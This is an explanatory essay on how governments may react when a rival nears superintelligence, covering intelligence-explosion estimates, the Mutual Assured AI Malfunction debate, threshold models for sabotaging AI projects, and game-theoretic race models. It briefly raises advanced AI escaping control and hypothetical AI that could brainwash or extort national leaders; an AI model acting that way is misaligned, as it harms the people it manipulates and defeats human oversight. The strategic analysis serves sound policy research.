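# Forecasting how governments will respond when superintelligence appears near

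## What is being forecast, and what governments could do

Forecasting how governments will respond to superintelligence means estimating what they will do when one country seems close to building artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people. It draws on AI research to estimate how soon such a system could arrive, and on the study of international relations, where scholars since Thucydides have asked why shifts in power lead to war. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind. The field is young, and in August 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS still judged in *Superpowers and AGI* that the effect of advanced AI on US-Chinese competition had received comparatively little rigorous study.

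Suppose intelligence agencies tell a head of government that a rival country's best AI company has handed most of its research to its own AI systems, and that each new generation is arriving sooner than the last. The agencies observed some of this and inferred the rest, and a few of their own analysts disagree. A useful forecast would give a probability for each action the government might take over the next six months and list the facts that would change those probabilities. The leading state is the country closest to superintelligence, and the trailing state is the rival that must decide how to respond.

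### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence greatly exceeds humans at nearly all of them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. A forecaster needs both terms because a trailing state that wants to prevent superintelligence may have to act when its rival has only AGI or less capable AI.

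An intelligence explosion, in which AI does the work of improving AI and so speeds up its own progress, could carry a country quickly from one to the other. The idea dates from 1966, and many specialists now take it seriously. Semafor reported in *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) that 23 of 25 AI experts surveyed the year before thought automating AI research could cause one.

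Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a two-step loop. AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it again. Because a company can copy these systems, they could add the equivalent of millions of top researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. The outcome depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, which compares the growth of the workforce with the rising difficulty of each new discovery. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at a constant rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1.

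The estimates of *r* that Chan and colleagues cite, from three subfields of AI, run from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Possible obstacles include shortages of computing power or data, tasks that AI cannot do, and training runs that take three months or more. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed on computing power, which may be the most serious of these. Even a modest lead could alarm a rival, because at ten times the current pace, a six-month lag would amount to five years of progress at today's rate.

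A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could resist effectively. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) also require that the holder be able to keep its position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will confer such an advantage, since the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. But they worry that a trailing state may act out of fear that a rival will gain one, even if that is impossible.

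Finally, preventive action is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas pre-emptive action responds to an attack that seems imminent, for example when one side sees the other fuelling its missiles. Writing on AI often confuses the two. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could prompt rivals to take "preemptive action", but a state that bombs a data centre for fear of what it may produce next year is acting preventively. Preventive attacks are harder to justify, at home and abroad, because leaders cannot point to an imminent attack.

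### Where AI stands in late 2026

Parts of the hypothetical case are already real. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside the company. Scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

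People still direct AI research. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND Corporation paper, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Opinions differ on how long that will last. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. Sceptics reply that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' capabilities, an argument that an OpenAI employee relays in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which partly answers that objection.

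Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI able to improve itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. So one head of government has already received something like the briefing in the hypothetical case, though it concerned AI companies in general rather than a rival state's project.

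### Eight things a government could do

A government can combine several of these responses, and most of them are also available to a leading state that fears losing its position.

- Disbelief or delay requires nothing, which makes it the default. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction.
- Speeding up its own programme takes chips, electricity, researchers and some confidence that the gap can still close. In 2024 a US congressional commission had already recommended a programme on the model of the Manhattan Project.
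- Taking control of private laboratories takes legal authority, and officials who can run a laboratory without driving away the people who make it work. A rival may assume such control whether or not it exists. Patell and Guest point to Chinese military researchers who treated Google DeepMind, a commercial company, as an extension of American state power.
- Theft requires a way into the rival's systems and enough computing power to run what comes out. The usual prize is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished system. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it "entirely possible" that China is already taking them from American companies. During an intelligence explosion, though, stolen weights would go out of date quickly.
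- Negotiation requires some means for each side to check what the other is doing. The game-theoretic model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a case where both states would rather pause together than race, yet each fears that the other will race on alone. The leading state can also offer reassurance, for instance by binding itself not to threaten its rivals' survival. Patell and Guest consider this hard to make credible, but easier if the rival is unsure what the leading state can do and what it intends.
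- Covert sabotage requires access to the project and a fair chance of doing lasting damage. It also requires a willingness to repeat the act, since engineers repair things. Some strategists hold that the mutual threat of it will restrain everyone, a thesis they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.
- Open strikes, on data centres for example, require weapons that can reach the targets and a leader prepared to risk war with a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States doing this over activity that looks harmless. They add that either might run the risk, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were a rival's decisive advantage.
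- Hardening its own projects takes money and, above all, time before the crisis. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient as a way of deterring conflict over AI.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Anyone choosing among these responses, or predicting which one a government will choose, faces uncertainty about the technology, what leaders will believe, and what their tools can achieve.

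Nobody knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen or whether it would yield a decisive advantage, and outsiders cannot see much of the evidence. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits, at the company's request, most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster, but conceded that policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of the pace. A government that has trouble judging a company at home will find it harder to judge one in a hostile country.

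Leaders may not believe even good evidence. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the air. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that some senior American officials still "did not believe, or did not want to believe" that their monopoly was over, and needed further intelligence to persuade them. AI progress is unlikely to leave such clear evidence. Patell and Guest set out three questions that a trailing state's leaders must also answer if the United States is ahead: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the Americans are on track to get one, and whether they would use it to threaten other states' survival. A leader who answers no to any of these has much less reason to attack.

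Speed makes such judgements worse. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They quote Robert Kennedy's view that a decision made within 24 hours would have been different and much riskier. This thought experiment is not evidence about AI, but it shows why past crises, in which leaders had days to think, may be a poor guide.

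One tool governments could use is sabotage, covert or open. Sabotage feasibility is the chance that it delays a rival's AI project long enough to change the outcome. Specialists disagree sharply about this. The strategists who proposed MAIM think AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt, Wildeford and Delaney argue the opposite in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work.

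These uncertainties multiply. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a forecaster puts the probability of each of three things between 30% and 80%: that the rival really is close, that the trailing state's leaders become convinced of it, and that, once convinced, they judge sabotage likely enough to work and order it. Multiplying these ranges puts the chance of sabotage between about 3% and 51%.

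The feasibility of sabotage is the widest of these gaps and the hardest to narrow. Researchers can study the technology through benchmarks, company data and experiments, and governments could require companies to disclose more. Researchers can study what governments believe through speeches, past crises and exercises in which officials respond to a simulated emergency. They have far less evidence on feasibility, because states keep their offensive abilities secret and companies do not publicise their weaknesses. A realistic test against a rival's project would itself be sabotage, and there is no public record of a state halting a frontier AI programme by force or stealth.

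Success is also hard to define because it depends on the technology. A three-month delay might be useless if the leading state is two years ahead and progress is steady, but decisive if the trailing state is close behind and about to automate its own research. Two governments with the same intelligence about a rival could therefore act differently because one thinks its saboteurs have a one-in-five chance of success and the other thinks the chance is four in five.

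## How the chance of successful sabotage changes what a state will do

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025), the best-known forecast of how great powers will behave on the way to superintelligence, assumes that sabotage is easy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data.

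### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country with a monopoly on superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, and that its rivals would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. They argue that no great power would accept either outcome, so each will disable any foreign project that threatens to lead to one, beginning with covert operations that spoil training runs and going as far as physical damage to the infrastructure. Every government can foresee this, so none dares make an outright bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), under which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. They point to the "relative ease" of sabotage and think MAIM already describes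 the position of the leading AI powers.

Wildeford and Delaney, replying a few weeks later, noticed that the argument shifts between predicting that states will behave this way and recommending that they do. Only the prediction matters here, but the two are hard to separate. If sabotage became difficult, some defenders of MAIM would want governments to keep it possible by deliberately leaving their own AI infrastructure exposed. A forecaster then has to ask whether any government would agree to that.

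Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation pointed out that a state threatened with sabotage may as well carry on with its AI project, since it loses the project whether it stops or is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that the threat still changes behaviour at the margin, because a determined rival has to spend money on protection that it would rather spend on research, and has a reason to avoid the research methods that alarm others most. This claim is more modest than the original one, since it allows for a slower race in which sabotage continues.

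### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that they think made nuclear deterrence work. They find that MAIM lacks four of them and that the other three are in doubt.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A launch is unmistakable | Missing: AI advances in small steps, and no single step obviously calls for a response |
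| Visibility | Each side sees missiles coming in time to react | Missing: a state could hide or disperse its project, and outsiders would struggle to judge how dangerous it is |
| Attribution | The victim knows who fired | Missing: advanced AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Each side can still launch after an attack | In doubt: nobody knows whether AI-enabled attacks could break a state's defences |
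| Retaliation that works | Nobody can intercept every missile | In doubt: a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere |
| Control of the weapon | A warhead cannot launch itself | In doubt: an advanced AI system might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know all of the above | Missing: states do not yet operate on MAIM's principles |

Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong test because MAD depends on retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state disrupts a project as soon as it looks like an imminent threat, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme. They call this pre-emption, though it is preventive action. A government planning sabotage does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and the prospect of sabotage can deter even if nobody learns who was responsible.

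They propose one red line, fully automated AI research, and expect that it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has seemed eager to test the threshold.

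This reply deals fairly well with attribution and surviving forces, but it makes two other conditions more important. A country that relies on sabotage has to see the danger early, while one that relies on retaliation can wait until the missiles are in the air. It also needs a method that actually stops the project, whereas a nuclear threat can keep the peace for decades without anyone carrying it out. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments have such a method, because frontier data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Wildeford and Delaney doubt it, for the reasons in the table. With the nuclear analogy set aside, most of the dispute is about whether sabotage is feasible.

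Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects to the analogy with nuclear deterrence because he argues that nuclear peace came from each side's inability to strike first and get away with it, whereas MAIM would make striking first a standing policy. He also thinks neither the United States nor China could credibly threaten the largest attacks, because neither could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He thinks it would be even worse if a rival did believe the threat, because each side would then watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

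### A threshold for attack

A simple model makes it easier to see how much depends on feasibility. Suppose the trailing state's leaders weigh up four things:

- *s*, the feasibility of sabotage, or the chance that it works
- *p*, the chance that the rival will dominate them if they do nothing
- *L*, how much they would lose from being dominated
- *c*, the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation and the risk of a wider war

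Sabotage removes the danger with probability *s*, so it is worth *s* × *p* × *L*, and the leaders attack if that exceeds *c*. Rearranging gives the lowest chance of success at which attacking makes sense:

*s\** = *c* / (*p* × *L*)

In this example with invented numbers, a state would lose 100 units if it were dominated, and its leaders put the probability of that at 0.3, so doing nothing carries an expected loss of 30. A covert operation adds an expected loss of 3, mostly from the risk of discovery, so it is worth trying if its chance of success is above 3/30, or 0.10. A missile strike adds 24, because it might start a war, so its threshold is 24/30, or 0.80. These leaders would try a covert operation with a one-in-eight chance of working but reject a missile strike with a three-in-four chance. If they come to think domination is twice as likely (*p* = 0.6), both thresholds halve, to 0.05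 and 0.40.

Suppose an outside forecaster thinks the leaders would rate a missile strike's chance of success somewhere between 20% and 70%, a reasonable range given how little is public. At *p* = 0.3, the whole range lies below the threshold of 0.80, so she can predict with some confidence that there will be no strike. At *p* = 0.6, the threshold is 0.40, which is inside the range. If she treats every value in the range as equally likely, the probability of a strike rises from zero to 60%. Evidence that narrowed the range to between 20% and 35% would return that probability to zero, while evidence that narrowed it to between 45% and 70% would lead her to firmly predict a strike. The two countries' interests are the same in all of these cases.

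A state that can choose among methods will prefer the one that leaves it best off. At *p* = 0.6, a covert operation with a 20% chance of success is worth 12 and costs 3, a net gain of 9. A missile strike with a 50% chance is worth 30 and costs 24, a net gain of 6. Both clear their thresholds, but the leaders choose the covert operation. They would choose the strike only if its chance of success were more than 35 percentage points higher than the covert operation's. Someone forecasting war therefore needs to know how much more likely open force is to work than stealth, as well as whether it would work.

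Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that when an attack costs almost nothing, there is little reason to hold back even if it will almost certainly fail. In the model, an operation costing 0.3 units needs only a 1% chance of success to be worth attempting. But Mueller adds that attacks small enough to deny may also achieve less, so *s* tends to fall along with *c*, and the model makes low-cost methods look better than they are.

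Failure may also cost more than success, which makes feasibility count twice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for a nuclear first strike in which the attacker strikes only if the prize exceeds

*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the destruction the attacker suffers if it fails, and *I* the cost of mounting it. With invented values of 5 for *I* and 100 for *D*, the prize must be worth 110 to justify a strike with an even chance of success, and 950 to justify one with a one-in-ten chance. The same pattern probably holds for a missile attack on data centres, though that is a smaller act than a nuclear first strike, because a state whose attack fails has provoked a nuclear power and still faces its superintelligence.

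Real leaders do not do this arithmetic, and some will refuse to risk nuclear war at any odds. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might well prefer to run the risk of American domination. The model helps show which disagreements affect the forecast. Two analysts whose estimates of *s* differ by a factor of three may make the same forecast if both estimates fall on the same side of the threshold.

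### Why easier sabotage need not mean more attacks

The model so far has only one player. Adding the leading state, which can see an attack coming and act on it, changes the relation between the feasibility of sabotage and conflict.

In the missile strike example, with *p* = 0.6, assume both governments know that the strike has an 80% chance of success. If the trailing state does nothing, its expected loss is 60. If it attacks, its expected loss is 36, which is 24 from the attack itself plus 12 from the 20% chance that the strike fails. It will attack unless it is offered something better, and the leading state has a strong reason to make an offer because an attack would probably destroy its project. A verified slowdown that cut the chance of domination from 0.6 to 0.3 would reduce the trailing state's expected loss to 30. Both governments would prefer that to an attack.

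Suppose instead that both states know the chance of success is only 10%. Attacking then has an expected loss of 78, which is worse than doing nothing, so the other state does not attack and the leading state has no need to concede anything.

Conflict comes when the trailing state is confident in its saboteurs and the leading state is confident in its defences. If the trailing state privately believes that sabotage has an 80% chance of success and the leading state believes the chance is 10%, the leading state concludes that an attack would be foolish, so it offers no concessions and carries on with its AI development. The trailing state sees no offer and attacks. If the leading state instead overrates its rival's saboteurs, it slows down or spends heavily on protection unnecessarily, and no attack follows.

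This applies an older theory. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides want. If a strong country has an 80% chance of beating a weak one, the weak one could hand over 80% of what they are fighting over, and both would avoid the destruction. One of his answers was that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and reasons to mislead the other about it. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same aircraft over its parades several times so that foreign observers would count more of them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies the theory to superintelligence, notes that states can use satellites to estimate the capacity of a rival's data centres but not to see what is running inside.

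Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, infers that the murky years before AGI are the most dangerous and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that speed is the problem, because hurried competitors cut corners on safety and security. Both could be right if openness reduces the danger but speed adds to it.

A verified slowdown also requires each side to accept inspections by the other. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think this is unusually hard for AI, because its military and civilian uses are so entangled that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. An inspector who learned where a rival's key facilities are and how they work would also have information a saboteur needs. A bargain that prevents an attack could therefore raise *s*, the chance that sabotage succeeds, and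 the leading state would consider this when deciding whether to sign.

### Secrets that cannot be shown

If disagreement about whether sabotage would work causes attacks, the trailing state could prevent one by proving what it can do. This is easy with missiles, which states test and parade for that purpose, but it may be impossible with covert sabotage.

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) explains why cyber operations, unlike nuclear weapons, are better used than threatened. A nuclear power can show off its weapons to make its threats more believable because the enemy has no effective defence against them. A cyber operation relies on weaknesses that the target does not know about, so if the attacker reveals the operation, the target repairs those weaknesses and the attacker loses the capability.

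Gartzke and Lindsay's main example is CANOPY WING, an alleged American Cold War programme whose details reached East German intelligence. It included plans to block Soviet military communications immediately before an attack. They doubt that anyone meant to use it alone, because the Soviets would eventually have restored their communications, and the repairs would have made much of the intelligence behind the operation useless. The planners would have had only one opportunity to use it, and they would have lost that opportunity by warning Moscow about it during a crisis.

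A government with a covert way into a rival's AI project would face the same choice. It cannot prove that *s* is high, so the leading state continues to believe that *s* is low, which creates the dangerous combination described above. The problem is worst for the methods with the lowest thresholds.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose getting around this with an escalation ladder, in which states start with limited interventions that show displeasure and a willingness to go further. They write that if all other communication fails, states can use early escalations to signal that a rival has crossed a line. This might work for a state that has several independent methods of sabotage and can give one up, but a state with only one would be showing its rival how to defend against it.

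### Closing windows

Fearon's other answer was that states may be unable to make promises that bind them later. Robert Powell developed this idea in 2006, showing that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other. The rising state would like to promise to stay moderate, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it has risen. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight before it loses power.

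Superintelligence would be an extreme case. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that after an ordinary treaty violation other countries can impose sanctions or refuse to trade, but nobody could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries would find a rival's superintelligence quite attractive if its owner could guarantee to share the proceeds and leave them alone, so the lack of that guarantee would be their reason to fight.

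One substitute Patell and Guest consider is to write respect for other states' sovereignty into the specification that governs how an AI system behaves, so that the system would refuse to help subjugate them. They concede that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the specified behaviour. A foreign government would also have to believe that nobody could secretly retrain the system.

Timing also matters because *s* can fall. Suppose leaders put *p* at 0.6 because they think it equally likely that the rival is on the verge of success, which would make *p* 0.9, or further off, which would make it 0.3. A missile strike has a 50% chance of working and costs 24, so striking today is worth 6 on average. If they could wait a year with *s* still at 50%, learn which case they are in, and strike only if the rival was on the verge of success, the strike would be worth 21 half the time and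 nothing otherwise, an average of 10.5. Waiting is better in this example, provided that the rival cannot finish within the year.

Now suppose the rival is fortifying its data centres, so that by next year a strike will have only a 20% chance of success. A strike would then not be worth launching even in the worst case, because the attacker would gain 18 and lose 24. Waiting is therefore worth nothing, and the leaders do better to strike today on poor information. These numbers are also invented, but they show that defence can provoke an attack as well as deter one. Protection already in place lowers *s* and discourages a strike, while a visible programme that will finish in eighteen months gives a nervous rival a reason to strike before then.

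This may be why Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could read as a drastic escalation. Mazarr instead recommends a large effort to disperse, conceal and defend American AI infrastructure, along with formal commitments not to attack China's. The two recommendations seem less opposed when timing is considered. Mazarr's plan is safest if the work is finished long before anyone thinks superintelligence is close. Doing the same work during a crisis could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

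### Would superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?

Everything above takes *p* as given. For a nuclear-armed state, *p* depends largely on whether its arsenal would still protect it from a superintelligent rival. Fearon concluded in a chapter of the RAND collection that it very probably would.

One argument starts with North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Even so, neither the United States, China nor South Korea can safely invade it, because it might destroy some of their cities first. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side tended to win wars between major powers. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. A vast economic lead does little to change that.

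To escape, the leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon doubts both.

- A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a superintelligent planner could not put a reliable probability on success. Cyberattacks on command systems would have mostly temporary effects, and the defender can isolate those systems more strictly.
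- A perfect defence would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably and arrive with swarms of decoys. If it managed that, the enemy could smuggle weapons in by other routes. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defence, has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo.

He makes an exception for AI that could reliably brainwash or extort the people who run a country. He considers the idea fanciful, but does not know what could be done about such an AI. He complains that some writers grant superintelligence any power consistent with physics, which makes policy discussion impossible.

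Leaders who accepted all this might put *p* at 0.05. The expected loss from doing nothing then drops to 5 units, the threshold for a covert operation rises to 0.60, and the threshold for a missile strike rises to 4.8, which is impossible to meet because a probability cannot exceed 1. On Fearon's view, we should expect no war over superintelligence between nuclear powers, only some low-effort sabotage.

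In the opposing case, Hendrycks and Khoja focus less on any particular superweapon than on how quickly a state with superintelligence could invent and field one advance after another. Fearon's reassurance depends almost entirely on countermeasures that take years to build, such as more decoys, better-isolated command systems and new ways to deliver a warhead. During an intelligence explosion, the leading state might move through several generations of weapons in that time. Fearon acknowledges that time lags could matter for conventional forces but gives them less weight in the nuclear case. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates a greater than 50% chance that the only country to build superintelligence would go on to gain a decisive advantage, and counts outgrowing the rest of the world as one of the routes.

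The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with years between a scientific discovery and a working factory. If so, rivals will have time to adapt, and no one will be able to gain total control at a single moment. Wildeford and Delaney had made a related point in 2025, when they estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. Khoja and Hendrycks reply that a gap of a few months can become enormous if the leader automates its research first.

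Fearon's argument about untested operations seems the strongest evidence on either side, because it concerns what a cautious attacker would dare to do and holds even if the attacker's technology is very good. But it is about what would happen, while *p* in the model is what the trailing state's leaders believe would happen. Mueller stresses that leaders' expectations matter more for stability than the technology does. A Chinese or American president who reads that AI companies expect a decisive advantage, and whose own advisers cannot rule it out, may set *p* at 0.3 whatever political scientists think. *c* does not depend on how this argument about the future comes out, because nuclear deterrence certainly holds today, while the rival's project is unfinished. A missile strike on the rival's data centres therefore carries the full risk of nuclear war.

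### What states do instead

The model should compare attack with the state's best alternative, rather than with doing nothing. If stealing the rival's research would cut *p* from 0.6 to 0.3, the thresholds for attack would double, back to 0.10 and 0.80, so a state that can steal the research has much less reason to bomb.

When both sides think sabotage would work, the leading state has to adjust the most. It can slow down or bargain, as in the example above. If it would rather keep going, it can use Mueller's three ways of discouraging attack: protection, which lowers *s*; threats of retaliation, which raise *c*; and reassurance or rewards, which lower *p* and *L*. Protection is expensive up front and only as good as its weakest point. Threats of retaliation are hard to make credible against small or deniable attacks, and a tit-for-tat response may not deter a state that is losing the race,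 which might gladly accept damage to its own project in return for damage to the leader's more advanced one. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher combination for the United States, in which it commits in advance to massive retaliation, fortifies its projects and keeps rivals guessing about their progress. By the reasoning about private information, keeping rivals guessing is the risky part of this combination.

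A trailing state that thinks sabotage would work, and knows its rival thinks so too, can get a good deal without attacking, so it is likely to issue warnings, demand inspections and name red lines.

If sabotage is unlikely to succeed, the trailing state can race, steal the leader's research, seek assurances, or strengthen its nuclear forces so that losing the race matters less. Fearon expects that any real erosion of deterrence would start an arms race with dangers of its own. The state may also be content to follow. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might let the Americans reach AGI first, take what they can through espionage, and rely on putting the technology to use faster. Sabotage would hurt such a government by damaging the research it hoped to copy.

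Theft and sabotage often begin with access to the same systems, which complicates the forecast. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the leading state faces a dilemma, because rivals will keep pace with its project if they can spy on it and may attack it if they cannot. Security tight enough to shut out spies should also shut out many covert saboteurs, leaving the trailing state with open force. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security would probably mean concentrating the work in fewer places, where a single strike could do more damage. So a leading state that improves its security may lower the chance of success, *s*, for covert operations and raise it for missiles, making a missile strike its rival's best option instead of covert sabotage.

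*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual threats of sabotage could hold AI development back only under narrow conditions. Security would have to be good enough to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals, but poor enough for governments to watch and disrupt each other's projects. The paper judges that visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably high while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that AI-driven surveillance may make covert sabotage harder over time. If that happens gradually and in public, it would be another case in which states can see their chance to sabotage shrinking.

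### What formal models assume

Game theorists have modelled the race to AGI several times, and their results depend heavily on which moves they allow.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between steady development and accelerated development that skimps on safety. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If either accelerates, both lose an amount, written here as *K*, because of the added risk of catastrophe. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance falls to *x*.

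A country that accelerates while its rival stays steady raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. If winning is worth *A* and losing is worth *B*, it gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) but takes on a catastrophe loss of *K*. If the gain exceeds *K*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If *K* is larger, it is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is stable as long as each expects it of the other. With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.3 for *x*, the gain is 16, so a *K* of 10 produces a race and a *K* of 25 makes restraint possible. If the game has many rounds, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if steady development brings larger benefits along the way.

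This model contains no sabotage, which amounts to setting *s* at zero. A country can hurt its rival only by advancing faster. The same is true of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where the states choose how fast to go. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information, which they list as a limitation. Disagreement about feasibility, a major cause of conflict in the analysis above, therefore cannot arise.

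Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a much more pessimistic result by allowing countries to sabotage each other. His opening game is also a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, because each country does better by choosing sabotage whether or not the other does. He then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition more intense and less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes cumulative risks to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

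RAND's summary of the paper doesn't mention the chance that sabotage might fail, though the payoff listed for sabotage may be an average over success and failure. Sabotage can dominate only if that average exceeds what the state loses by attempting it, which means *s* must already be above the threshold. If the chance of success were low enough, the same game would have a different equilibrium, possibly a plain race like that of Abraham and colleagues. Anyone who cites Root's result as a forecast is therefore assuming that sabotage is likely enough to succeed.

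Katzke and Futerman treat the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. In their illustration, two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, holding back has the higher expected payoff once a state thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold is this low because they assign racing a very low value, which reflects the dangers they see in it: war, loss of control, and the concentration of power inside the winning country.

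In their game, the possibility of an attack is one reason not to race, but no player can choose to attack. They suppose that a rival might think a limited attack could destroy enough infrastructure to erase the American lead, and might prefer that gamble to permanent insecurity, though they do not claim the attack would certainly succeed. They give three conditions, any of which would let the United States race without a serious risk of great-power war: its rivals have not realized what superintelligence means, it can hide its progress from them, or they think they can win. The threshold model adds a fourth, that its rivals understand the danger but do not believe an attack would stop it.

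## What is known about whether an AI project can be sabotaged

The threshold model treats *s*, the chance that sabotage works, as a single number. Analysts who disagree about *s* often define success differently, for example as getting into a rival's systems or as stopping its research for good. Public evidence covers some parts of the question much better than others.

### The parts of feasibility

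- Access is the chance that an attacker can reach the project at all.
- Effect is the chance that an attacker who gets that far damages something the project needs.
- Delay is how far the damage sets the research back.
- Recovery time is how long the developer takes to restore what it lost.
- Identification is the chance that the victim learns who did it.
- Repeatability is whether the attacker can do it again once the victim has responded.

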